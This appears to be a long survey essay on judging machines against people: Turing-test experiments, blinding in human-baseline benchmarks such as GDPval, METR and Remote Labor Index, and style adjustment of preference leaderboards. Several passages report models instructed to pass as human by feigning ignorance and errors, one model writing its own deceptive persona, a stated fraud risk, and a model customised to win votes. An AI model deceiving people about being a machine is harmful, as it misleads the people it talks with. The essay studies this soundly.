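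The contest is weak evidence about how people judge machines. The organisers had told the judges that at least two witnesses were human, and equipment failures left exactly two humans in the contest. A judge who took Clay for a computer so had to call some program human, which may explain one or two of the errors. But the reason given for rejecting Clay, who was human, is the one Turing predicted would expose a machine.

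### What a persona changes

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 games with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific. Participants took turns as interrogator and witness. The interrogator had five minutes to chat with a human and a machine side by side, with each message limited to 300 characters. The interrogator then said which one was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason.

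The machine witnesses were three language models, GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA was included to check that interrogators weren't merely guessing. If they were, every machine would win half its games, no matter how well it imitated a person.

GPT-4.5 and Llama were each tested with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

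The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine. The last column is the blinding index, here 1 minus twice the overall win rate.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall | Blinding index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | −0.46 |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.1, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% | 0.28 |
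| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% | 0.58 |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model more capable. It changed how the model wrote and how much knowledge its messages needed to show. The persona's slang replaced the polished register that people associate with chatbots, its introversion made short messages plausible, and its age, 19, made gaps in knowledge plausible. An earlier two-player experiment by Jones and other colleagues used a more direct prompt, which told the model that it was "not very knowledgeable about stuff" and "pretty bad at math" (quoted in Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026, *A Rigorous Turing Test*).

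Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA at passing as human, although it is far more capable. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. A program can therefore have a win rate near 20% because it converses either too poorly or too well to seem human.

Interrogators rarely tested the abilities Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most common reasons for their verdicts were linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%). One of the more reliable reasons was that a witness did not know something "that any AI should know". This extends Turing's point about arithmetic to general knowledge.

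Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried to make the witness abandon its instructions. Few used these methods, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Frequent chatbot use did not predict accuracy, although experience with AI writing had helped Russell and colleagues' expert readers recognise the words and sentence patterns common in it when they judged articles. Messages of 300 characters leave little room for those cues, and a persona that uses slang would suppress many of them.

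### Why 73% is not indistinguishable

Interrogators could not reliably pick out the human when either model had the persona, so Jones and Bergen conclude that both models passed. But two sources are indistinguishable only if no method can tell them apart better than chance, and reversing the interrogators' verdicts on GPT-4.5 would identify the human in 73% of games. Like the physicians who misidentified CaBot's discussions, the interrogators often told the two sources apart but mislabeled them.

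Llama's 56% is closer to chance, but it averages the results of two groups. The undergraduates were right slightly more often than wrong, while the Prolific participants chose Llama over the real person in almost two-thirds of games.

A simplified game shows how a machine can seem more human than people do. Suppose every witness displays some level of knowledge, people's levels follow a bell curve, and the interrogator picks whichever witness is closer to the human average. If the machine always displays a level *a* standard deviations from that average, it wins whenever the person is further away:

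P(machine wins) = 2(1 − Φ(|a|)),

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

| Machine's distance from the human average | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.35 | 73% |
| 0.67 | 50% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 5% |

A machine that shows far too much knowledge loses as often as one that shows far too little, because only the size of its distance from the average person matters. This may be roughly why GPT-4o and ELIZA had similar results. A machine with exactly average knowledge wins every game, because real people are nearly always a little above or below average. But anyone who saw several of its games could recognise it, because it never varies.

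To be indistinguishable from people, the machine would have to vary its level from game to game as they do. It would then win half its games. But a machine with its level fixed at 0.67 would also win half, so even a win rate of exactly 50% does not prove that two sources are indistinguishable.

As Jones and Bergen point out, real interrogators compare witnesses with their own idea of a person, which may be wrong. They add that if two people competed, one might also seem more human than the other, and that human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. This is a good answer to the objection that a win rate above 50% means the imitation failed. But the model can still be distinguished from people, just as a person who won 73% of games would stand out from other people.

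Turing's own criterion was looser. He asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as they are when a man imitates a woman. A machine can meet that standard even if interrogators are wrong so consistently that reversing their answers would usually identify it.

Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks may explain why a model fails but cannot by themselves explain why it succeeds, since it has to seem more human than a real person. This argument would be more convincing if interrogators relied less on surface features. More than a quarter of their reasons concern linguistic style, so slang alone could decide some games, especially against a person who writes carefully.

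### Longer games

Temtsin and colleagues object that five minutes is too short and that most experiments leave out Turing's comparison with a man imitating a woman. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo and 37 between a man and a woman, all with no time limit. Interrogators identified the model in 36 of its games but were right in only 16 of the games between a man and a woman, so the model clearly failed by Turing's criterion.

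The extra time probably does not explain the difference from Jones and Bergen's results. In the New Zealand study, games against GPT-4-Turbo lasted about 14 minutes on average, but judges were not significantly more accurate in longer games. Jones and Bergen also repeated their experiment on Prolific with a fixed 15 minutes. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games with the persona prompt, Llama won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5's win rate was lower than GPT-4.5's but closer to the 50% that an indistinguishable machine would get.

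The model and its instructions are a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was older than any of the language models in the American games. Its instructions were to answer "in formal language" in at most two sentences, but also to make frequent grammatical errors. Few students chat formally, so the instructions may have restored the formal tone that Jones and Bergen's persona removed. GPT-4o, which had no persona in the American games, also lost most of its games.

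Temtsin and colleagues reasonably object that youthful personas lower the interrogator's expectations. They cite Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, for whom judges may have made allowances. But asking a model to sound formal does not make the test neutral, because it gives the interrogator a cue that has little to do with intelligence.

The interrogators and human witnesses in New Zealand also came from the same university, so the interrogators could ask about things only locals would know. Jones and Bergen suggest that shared knowledge may have helped their undergraduates, who were more accurate than the Prolific participants.

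### The Finnish test

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2, a newer model, to fail on local knowledge. They ran their test in Finnish, which is much scarcer than English in training data and differs greatly between its formal and spoken forms. Each of the 36 participants was both judge and respondent. A judge sent the same written question to a person and the model, compared the answers, and repeated this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

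In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers had announced in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, so it passed. That standard is easy to meet with so few judges. Among the 33 who gave a definite answer, 52% were right, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 67%. The test also had no weak opponent like ELIZA to show whether the judges could catch a poor imitation.

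The reasons that judges gave after each question say more than the totals. Segersven and Henttonen scored these 178 judgments with the same formula as Bang's index:

| Basis of the judgment | Share of judgments | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang or grammar | 33% | −0.35 |
| Memories, tastes and other signs of a self | 41% | 0.14 |
| Known abilities and limits of AI | 14% | 0.29 |

The rest relied on evidence of life in the physical world or on consistency between answers, neither of which had a clear effect.

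Judges who relied on language were often wrong because they thought only a person would write spoken Finnish. They gave this reason in 23 judgments, of which 2 were right, 15 wrong and 6 undecided. In one exchange, a judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. The first answered in a casual tone, advising less worry about what other people think. The second suggested taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the first as human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb, and ignored the content of the answers.

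These mistakes cancelled out the better judgments, so the total was near zero. The judges could see a difference between the two sources, but many misunderstood it. If they learned that models now write good spoken Finnish, they might do much better against the same model.

The researchers asked the model to write its own instructions, which were to seem believable rather than "intelligent or helpful". It could forget details, contradict itself a little and dodge questions, but it had to avoid lists, balanced arguments and understanding everything too quickly. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human one. This removed length as a cue, which may have made the model harder to identify.

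### Is hiding ability a skill?

Defenders of the test can reply that imitating human limits is an ability. Making a believable arithmetic mistake requires knowing which mistakes people make, and feigning ignorance well requires knowing what a student in Finland would have heard of. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, a model had the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear, a shortcoming that instructions to seem less clever would not have fixed.

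Some evidence suggests that this ability grows with a model's other abilities. GPT-4.5 usually failed to seem human when the basic prompt told it to, whereas ChatGPT 5.2 wrote instructions that reduced the Finnish judges' accuracy to chance. The comparison is only suggestive, because Jones and Bergen did not ask GPT-4.5 to write its own persona. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play imitation games with one another instead of with people. The resulting scores ranked the models much as standard benchmarks do.

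These results only partly support the reply. A game between models can reward a strong model for copying another, but tests with people also reward anything that happens to fit the interrogator's expectations. ELIZA won some games because it was rude, and Weintraub's program benefited from nonsense, though neither program had a model of human limits.

A fairer test of the skill makes the human competitor imitate someone too. For *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it impersonate that person in conversations with friends and colleagues. In ten rounds, the system competed with a friend who was also impersonating the researcher, and interrogators chose the system as the real researcher seven times. In another twenty, it competed with the actual researcher, whom interrogators chose thirteen times. Neither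 result differs significantly from chance, so the experiment mainly demonstrates the method. The method's advantage is that general knowledge matters less, because both impostors have to reproduce one person's knowledge and writing style.

Imitation also matters for safety, because a model that can pass for an ordinary stranger could help run a fraud. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*, Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be very good at it. A test of the fraud risk should reward a model for hiding what it knows. A law firm choosing between two tenancy agreements, however, has no use for this skill. A believable drafting error might help a model pass for a solicitor, but it would leave the firm's client worse off.

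## Human baselines on professional work

The law firm wants to know whether a model drafts tenancy agreements as well as its solicitors do. Several large evaluations now make the same comparison for whole occupations, and people cite the results to claim that models match professionals or are still far behind them. In each evaluation, somebody judges a professional's work against a model's, and often has ways to work out which is which.

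### What GDPval's graders could see

OpenAI's GDPval study contains 1,320 tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files to work from, and a finished product such as a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. An expert needs about seven hours to produce the finished product.

Patwardhan and colleagues used 220 of the tasks to compare seven models with the experts. A grader from the relevant occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

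Claude Opus 4.1 came first in these 2025 results. Graders judged 47.6% of its products better than or as good as the expert's, and preferred the expert's in the other 52.4% of comparisons. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

The blinding was incomplete because the researchers removed model names from filenames but left the style and content of each product unchanged, according to a footnote in the paper. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes identified itself by name. The first two habits are only hints, and they may have had opposite effects. A grader who associates em dashes with chatbots would correctly suspect OpenAI's models, whereas "I" may have made Claude's work seem more human, since readers have often taken personal pronouns as a sign of a human author.

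Formatting faults were another cue to the source. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs had stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. Graders should mark these faults down because a client would mind them, but a grader who had seen a few such files could also recognise the next one as GPT-5's. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its layouts and avoid unusual characters, the black squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Better files could explain the whole gain, but some of it may have come from graders no longer recognising the model.

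Graders who recognized a model's work could have rated it lower or higher, depending on what they thought of machine work. The footnote doesn't estimate how many graders noticed the cues, so only the label experiments indicate how large the effect could be. If half the shift between true and swapped labels is attributed to the true label, that label lowered models' results by about 7 points in the Queneau study and 19 points for Zhu and colleagues' summaries.

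If GDPval's graders could have named the source correctly in three pairs out of four, a blinding index of 0.5, Claude would have lost half as much, between 3 and 9 points. Without that loss, its 47.6% would have been between 51% and 57%. Professionals who spend an hour on a comparison probably rely less on their beliefs about the source than the people in those experiments did, but even the smaller correction would have put Claude above 50%.

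### From expert graders to model judges

In later GDPval results, several models scored above 50%, and the best won or tied about 74% of comparisons. At that level, quality is a strong cue to the source, which it was not when Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%.

Reports of the scores sometimes omit the warning about style. Epoch AI, which republishes results from the public GDPval leaderboard, describes an expert who ranks the two pieces of work "without knowing which is which". OpenAI's researchers wrote only that they had kept the comparisons as blind as they could.

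Expert grading also takes a lot of professional time, about 2,000 hours for one model's 1,980 comparisons at an hour each. The benchmark tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, do not include GDPval. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks recent models on GDPval tasks, and in late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which the gap between two players predicts how often one will beat the other. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

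The ratings do not show how far these models are from human experts. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version set the scale so that the experts' work scored about 1000, but the November version sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 and rates the others relative to it.

The graders have also changed. The June version used three leading models as judges, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a panel for the current one. Artificial Analysis describes the comparisons as blind, but removing the names may do little to hide the source from judges that can recognise each company's models by their writing, as some recent models can.

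### Code that maintainers had already accepted

A judge may also have seen the human work before. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had to deal with this in a March 2026 study that used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch (a set of code changes), and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. METR studied whether the projects' maintainers would accept the patches that passed.

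Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where such reviews normally take place, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches a second time. METR treats this as the highest score a model could reasonably reach, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower than their automated test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

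The researchers do not claim that the maintainers "cannot figure out the source". A maintainer might remember a human patch because it is part of the project's code, and AI code often has typical mistakes and a typical style. The table below starts from the example of a model with a 34% acceptance rate and assumes invented effects of recognition. It shows the results the same maintainers would have given if they had recognised nothing.

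| Effect of recognition (invented) | Model patches accepted without it | Human patches accepted without it | Adjusted score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 68% | 50% |
| Maintainers accepted five human patches because they remembered them | 34% | 57% | 59% |
| Maintainers rejected 4% of the model's patches because they looked machine-made | 38% | 68% | 56% |
| Both of the above | 38% | 57% | 66% |
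| Maintainers accepted 4% of the model's patches because they trusted the model | 30% | 68% | 44% |

Remembering a human patch or distrusting a machine-made one lowers the model's adjusted score, while only trust in the model raises it. So if recognition had any effect, it probably made the models look worse than they were.

The effect was probably not large, since the maintainers rejected 15 of the 47 human patches, and anyone who remembered that the project had accepted a patch would have had good reason to accept it again. Some of the reasons they gave for rejections also leave little room for prejudice, such as a patch not solving the problem. "Code quality", which covers wordy code and breaches of a project's conventions, is more a matter of opinion, so a belief about the source could affect that judgment more.

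The human sample is also small. Of 47 patches, 32 were accepted, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80% for the human rate. The example model's adjusted score could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 63%, even if its own 34% were exact. METR's published intervals do not include this uncertainty.

People and models also worked under different conditions. Human programmers usually revise a patch after feedback, while each model had one attempt. METR therefore warns against treating the results as a direct comparison between the two. Revision may also have made the human patches easier to recognise, because code that has been through a project's review is likely to follow its conventions.

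### A reference that evaluators know is human

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI work without trying to hide the source. They collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video and game development, and gave AI agents the same briefs. Evaluators compared the agent's product with the human one, which the instructions called the "reference", and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. Three evaluators judged each project, and the majority decided.

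An open reference is useful because it shows the standard of work a client had accepted. If it contained small flaws, evaluators had to tolerate similar ones in the agent's product. But their training also covered typical AI faults, such as nonsensical text in images, so they knew which product was likely to have them. An evaluator who searches one product for such faults will find more in that product.

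The researchers also checked favourable verdicts more thoroughly than unfavourable ones. They re-examined every case in which evaluators had rated the agent's product at least as good as the human one, to remove mistakes in the agent's favour. To look for mistakes against the agents, two of the researchers re-examined one comparison from each of 50 random projects. They found none, which still allows an error rate of up to 5.8% with 95% confidence. The best agent in 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. If evaluators had wrongly failed 5.8% of the rest, its true completion rate would have been about 8%.

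The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but that is weak evidence of accuracy when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree 95% of the time.

Even so, prejudice cannot explain most of the failures. About 18% of the agents' products had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. One typical failure was a video eight seconds long instead of eight minutes, which anyone would reject even without knowing who made it.

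An evaluator's belief about the source matters more when the work is nearly good enough, and such work is now more common. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the index. That is about 95 of the 230 projects that the researchers keep private for scoring, compared with about six for Manus. Rechecking every success would take far more work than it did in 2025, and many more verdicts probably depend on small differences in quality.

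### Physicians rating their colleagues' answers

Medical comparisons often hide who wrote each answer. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Healink, an AI system that answers patients' questions after treatment. Sixteen physicians scored answers to 85 real questions for accuracy and completeness, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI system had written each one. They consistently rated the AI answers above those of their colleagues.

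Scores for accuracy and completeness cannot show whether physicians can distinguish the two kinds of answer, although the paper describes the comparison as a test of this. A physician may recognise an AI answer and still think it is better. Testing whether physicians can tell the answers apart requires asking them to guess the source, as in the CaBot study.

The human answers in the Healink study came from doctors handling 40 to 60 such questions per shift. Guan and colleagues treat these answers as a reference for current practice, not a gold standard. That is a sensible baseline for a clinic deciding what its patients should receive. However, doctors with that workload probably write briefly, and brief answers tend to lose points for completeness. Their brevity may also have helped raters recognise which answers came from colleagues.

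That recognition could have biased the result either way. If raters sympathised with a busy colleague and scored the short answers generously, the scores understate the AI's lead. The scores overstate it if raters mistook the fuller answers for the work of a conscientious doctor and rewarded them for that, as may have happened with CaBot.

### People who use models

All these comparisons assume that people did the human work themselves. To test that assumption, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones in the summer of 2025. They recorded keystrokes and pasted text to infer who had used a model to write answers. Fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific had done so, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk.

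Xu and Malkin detected no model use in a separate Prolific group they had asked to avoid AI. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced model use but also made the data worse. Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of who had used a model, and people earning $1.25 for a five-minute survey have less reason to take care than professionals. Still, the gap between the two websites shows that an evaluator cannot assume a low rate of model use without checking.

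If people submit a model's answers as their own, the evaluation partly compares the model with itself. Suppose a model beats genuine human work 76% of the time, and an equally good model wrote a share c of the supposedly human texts. It should win about half of the comparisons with those texts, so its overall win rate will be

0.76(1 − c) + 0.5c.

If a model wrote 10% of the supposedly human texts, the model's win rate falls only to 73%. If a model wrote 80% of them, the win rate falls to 55%, and the evaluator may conclude that people are nearly as good as the model.

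An expert who uses a model well may also do better than either alone. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) compared models with two sets of human work on the 220 public GDPval tasks. Experts produced one set alone and the other with help from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7. The model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted experts about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. The assisted experts also took about 23% less time.

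Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did the judging for that study. It agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 84%). It might also favour work that another model had helped to write. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but a fall by half would matter to any claim that models match professionals.

Experts can serve as a baseline whether they work with or without AI. Comparing a model with unassisted experts shows whether it can match a person's own work, while comparing it with assisted experts shows what a firm would gain by replacing staff who already use AI. If some participants use a model without saying so, the comparison can't establish either.

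When human writers use models without disclosing it, judges can also find it harder to guess the source of a text. In the formula for the observed gap, D = T + b(p − q), q is the share of human texts that judges attribute to a model. Human texts with model features raise q, which shrinks the bias b(p − q) because judges who distrust models then mark down both human and model texts. The use of models also changes T, since it changes the quality of the human work. An evaluator who saw judges guess less accurately might think the comparison had become more reliable, even though models had helped produce some of the human texts.

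People may also write more like models without using one. Xu and Malkin cite research by Yakura and colleagues, who found that people have become more likely to use words that models favour, such as "delve". If this continues, a judge who relies on vocabulary will wrongly attribute more human work to models.

Evaluators can avoid both problems by using older human work, but this has drawbacks. Models probably contributed little to the patches that METR resubmitted, but maintainers could have remembered the patches. Most of the freelance projects whose dates Mazeika and colleagues know are from the previous five years. ChatGPT came out during that period, so some of the freelancers may have used it.

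### What reporting standards ask for

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also report the participants' scores, any differences between the human and model tests, and the test conditions, including what resources participants could use. Developers without a human baseline should explain why.

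The item on resources should show whether participants were allowed to use a model, though not whether some used one against the rules. None of these items covers whether graders knew the source of the answers, which cues remained after names were removed, or which source graders would have guessed. This omission matters little for multiple-choice tests, which a program can mark against a key, but much more for reports, designs and medical advice, where the score depends on someone's judgement.

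Many developers leave out even basic facts about their human baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, and found that only 49 had a human baseline. Of those 49, one stated a time limit for the people who took the test, and one gave the resolution of their screens. *HumanVQA* recorded 14 pieces of information about each benchmark, including how many people took part and how they were recruited, but did not record whether the scoring was blind.

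## Adjusting preference votes for length, formatting and tone

Preference evaluations have the same problem on a much larger scale. Visitors to Arena vote on pairs of unnamed answers, and an answer may win because it is longer, has tidier lists or sounds more cheerful. Arena leaves the answers unchanged and adjusts the votes afterwards using a method it calls style control, which estimates how people would have voted if both answers had the same length and amount of formatting.

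### From votes to a ranking

Arena turns votes into a ranking with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) traces the idea back to at least 1929 and lists other uses, such as ranking sports teams, scientific journals and brands of wine. The formula gives each model a single number, its strength β, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

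log-odds(A beats B) = βA − βB.

The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, its odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and its log-odds are 0.41, so A's strength is 0.41 higher than B's. Two equally strong models each win half the time, so their log-odds are 0.

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The formula can compare two models that never met in a vote. If A is 0.41 stronger than B, and B is 0.41 stronger than C, then A should beat C about 69% of the time. Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by about 174 to put them on the chess rating scale, where a difference of 0.41 is about 70 points.

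The formula is also easy to extend, which Arena's *FAQ* gives as one reason for using it. Style control adds one term:

log-odds(A beats B) = βA − βB + γ·z.

- βA and βB are the strengths of the two models, now without the part that measured style accounts for.
- z is the difference in style between the two answers. For length, it is positive if A's answer is longer, negative if B's is longer, and zero if they are equally long.
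- γ is the effect of one unit of z on the log-odds. The computer estimates it from the votes at the same time as the strengths, and a γ of zero would mean that style made no difference.

When there are several style features, each has its own z and γ. Suppose A is 0.16 stronger than B, γ for length is 0.25, and an answer twice as long as the other counts as one unit.

| Length of A's answer | z | Log-odds | A's win rate |
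|---|---|---|---|
| Twice B's | 1 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 | 60% |
| Same as B's | 0 | 0.16 | 54% |
| Half of B's | −1 | 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 | 48% |

If A always writes twice as much as B, the ordinary ranking puts A 70 points ahead. The adjusted ranking uses the middle row, where A would win 54% of the votes, so A's lead shrinks to 28 points.

### Arena's adjustments

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, introduced style control in August 2024 in *Does style matter?*. It measured the length of each answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted the headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so that 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. It then put all the features on a common scale so that their coefficients (the values of γ) are comparable.

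| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so when the formula leaves length out, the coefficient for lists includes part of the effect of length, and lists seem to matter more. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which also measured vocabulary and sentence structure, found similar overlaps in about 137,000 French votes on 116 models.

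The adjustment changed some ranks a lot. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. GPT-4o-mini had ranked just above the August 2024 version of the larger GPT-4o, but after the adjustment it ranked five places below it. ChatGPT-4o stayed 1st, but Grok-2 fell from a tie for 2nd to 5th.

In April 2025, Arena added emoji and tone to its formula. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. With the new formula, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said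 that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version of Maverick to appeal to people's preferences.

Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, runs a similar ranking in which people compare two answers during ordinary conversations. *SEAL Showdown* (2025) reports that an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer (people could also call a tie). After adjustment for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat took the lead.

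People tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they associate the wait with careful thought. Someone who knows which models are slow can also use the wait to guess which one is answering, and editing the text would not prevent this.

*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that Arena's main ranking has used style control by default since May 2025. The paper describes a separate arena that uses the same four features. It estimates the length coefficient at 0.169 in one stage and 0.394 in another, but both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with Arena's 0.249.

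Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several changes since then. In August 2025, Arena returned its ranking of search tools to the ordinary formula because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, it began counting votes from chats that it had turned into a blind comparison partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the visitor had been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias. It also discards votes from conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering, for instance by asking its name. These are less than 4% of all votes. The filter does not remove votes from visitors who recognise a model from its writing.

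### Predicting a vote at equal length

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of answers that GPT-4 Turbo had written. The benchmark was easy to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when researchers told it to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

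Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the two sets of answers were equally long. They worked it out in three steps:

1. Fit a formula that predicts the judge's preference from the model that wrote the answer, the difference in length, and how difficult the instruction is for the comparison model.
2. Set the difference in length to zero and leave everything else unchanged.
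3. Average the predicted preferences over the 805 instructions.

The result is a prediction of how often GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, would choose a model's answers if the answers being compared were equally long. Nobody writes equal-length answers to test this prediction. Unlike Arena's method, this one estimates a separate length coefficient for each model and lets the effect of extra length level off when the difference is large.

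The adjustment made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. With the same instructions to be detailed or concise, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. An early version of GPT-4, which gave short answers, rose from 23.6% to 38.1%, while several smaller models with long answers fell.

Dubois and colleagues also found that the adjusted ranking was closer to Arena's, with a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The closer match is also weak evidence that the adjusted score measures substance, because Arena had not yet introduced style control and its votes still reflected people's preference for longer answers. It suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's judgments favored length more than people's votes did, and that the adjustment removed the excess.

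### Changing the style and keeping the content

The coefficients above are correlations. A long answer might win because it is long, or because a model that knows more has more to say. Researchers can test the first explanation by rewriting an answer so that only its style changes, then having a judge score both versions.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) took a small model's answers to Arena-Hard-Auto, another benchmark with a model judge, and told GPT-4o-mini to rewrite them in several styles without changing or removing any facts. For comparison, they changed one important fact in each original answer themselves, for instance by replacing "always" with "never".

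| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalised brevity and sarcasm far more than errors. It may have missed many of the errors, so the table does not show that it gave style more weight than errors it had detected. The shortest versions may also have lost useful explanation, even if they kept every fact. But neither problem explains why an irritating, sarcastic tone lost the model almost its whole score, since the facts were meant to stay the same. A client might well dislike the tone too, but probably not more than wrong advice.

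Ji and colleagues built a larger test, SciStyleBench, from 600 research ideas in conference papers. A model rewrote each idea in 15 ways. Some versions changed only the presentation, such as by making it wordier, grander or more confident, while others removed or damaged the substance. Four general-purpose models scored the ideas. Scores for the style-only versions differed from those for a simple paraphrase by 0.566 points on average. The difference was largest for clarity, which style should affect, at 1.185 points. Feasibility came next at 0.702, although describing an experiment more boldly does not make it easier to carry out.

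The average counts shifts in both directions, so it includes any random variation in the judges' scores. Some rewrites also changed the content. Human annotators checked 240 pairs meant to differ only in style and found that 92.5% kept the same substance. The effect could still matter for decisions. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, a change of style replaced 4.6% of the top 5 and 15.9% of the top 30.

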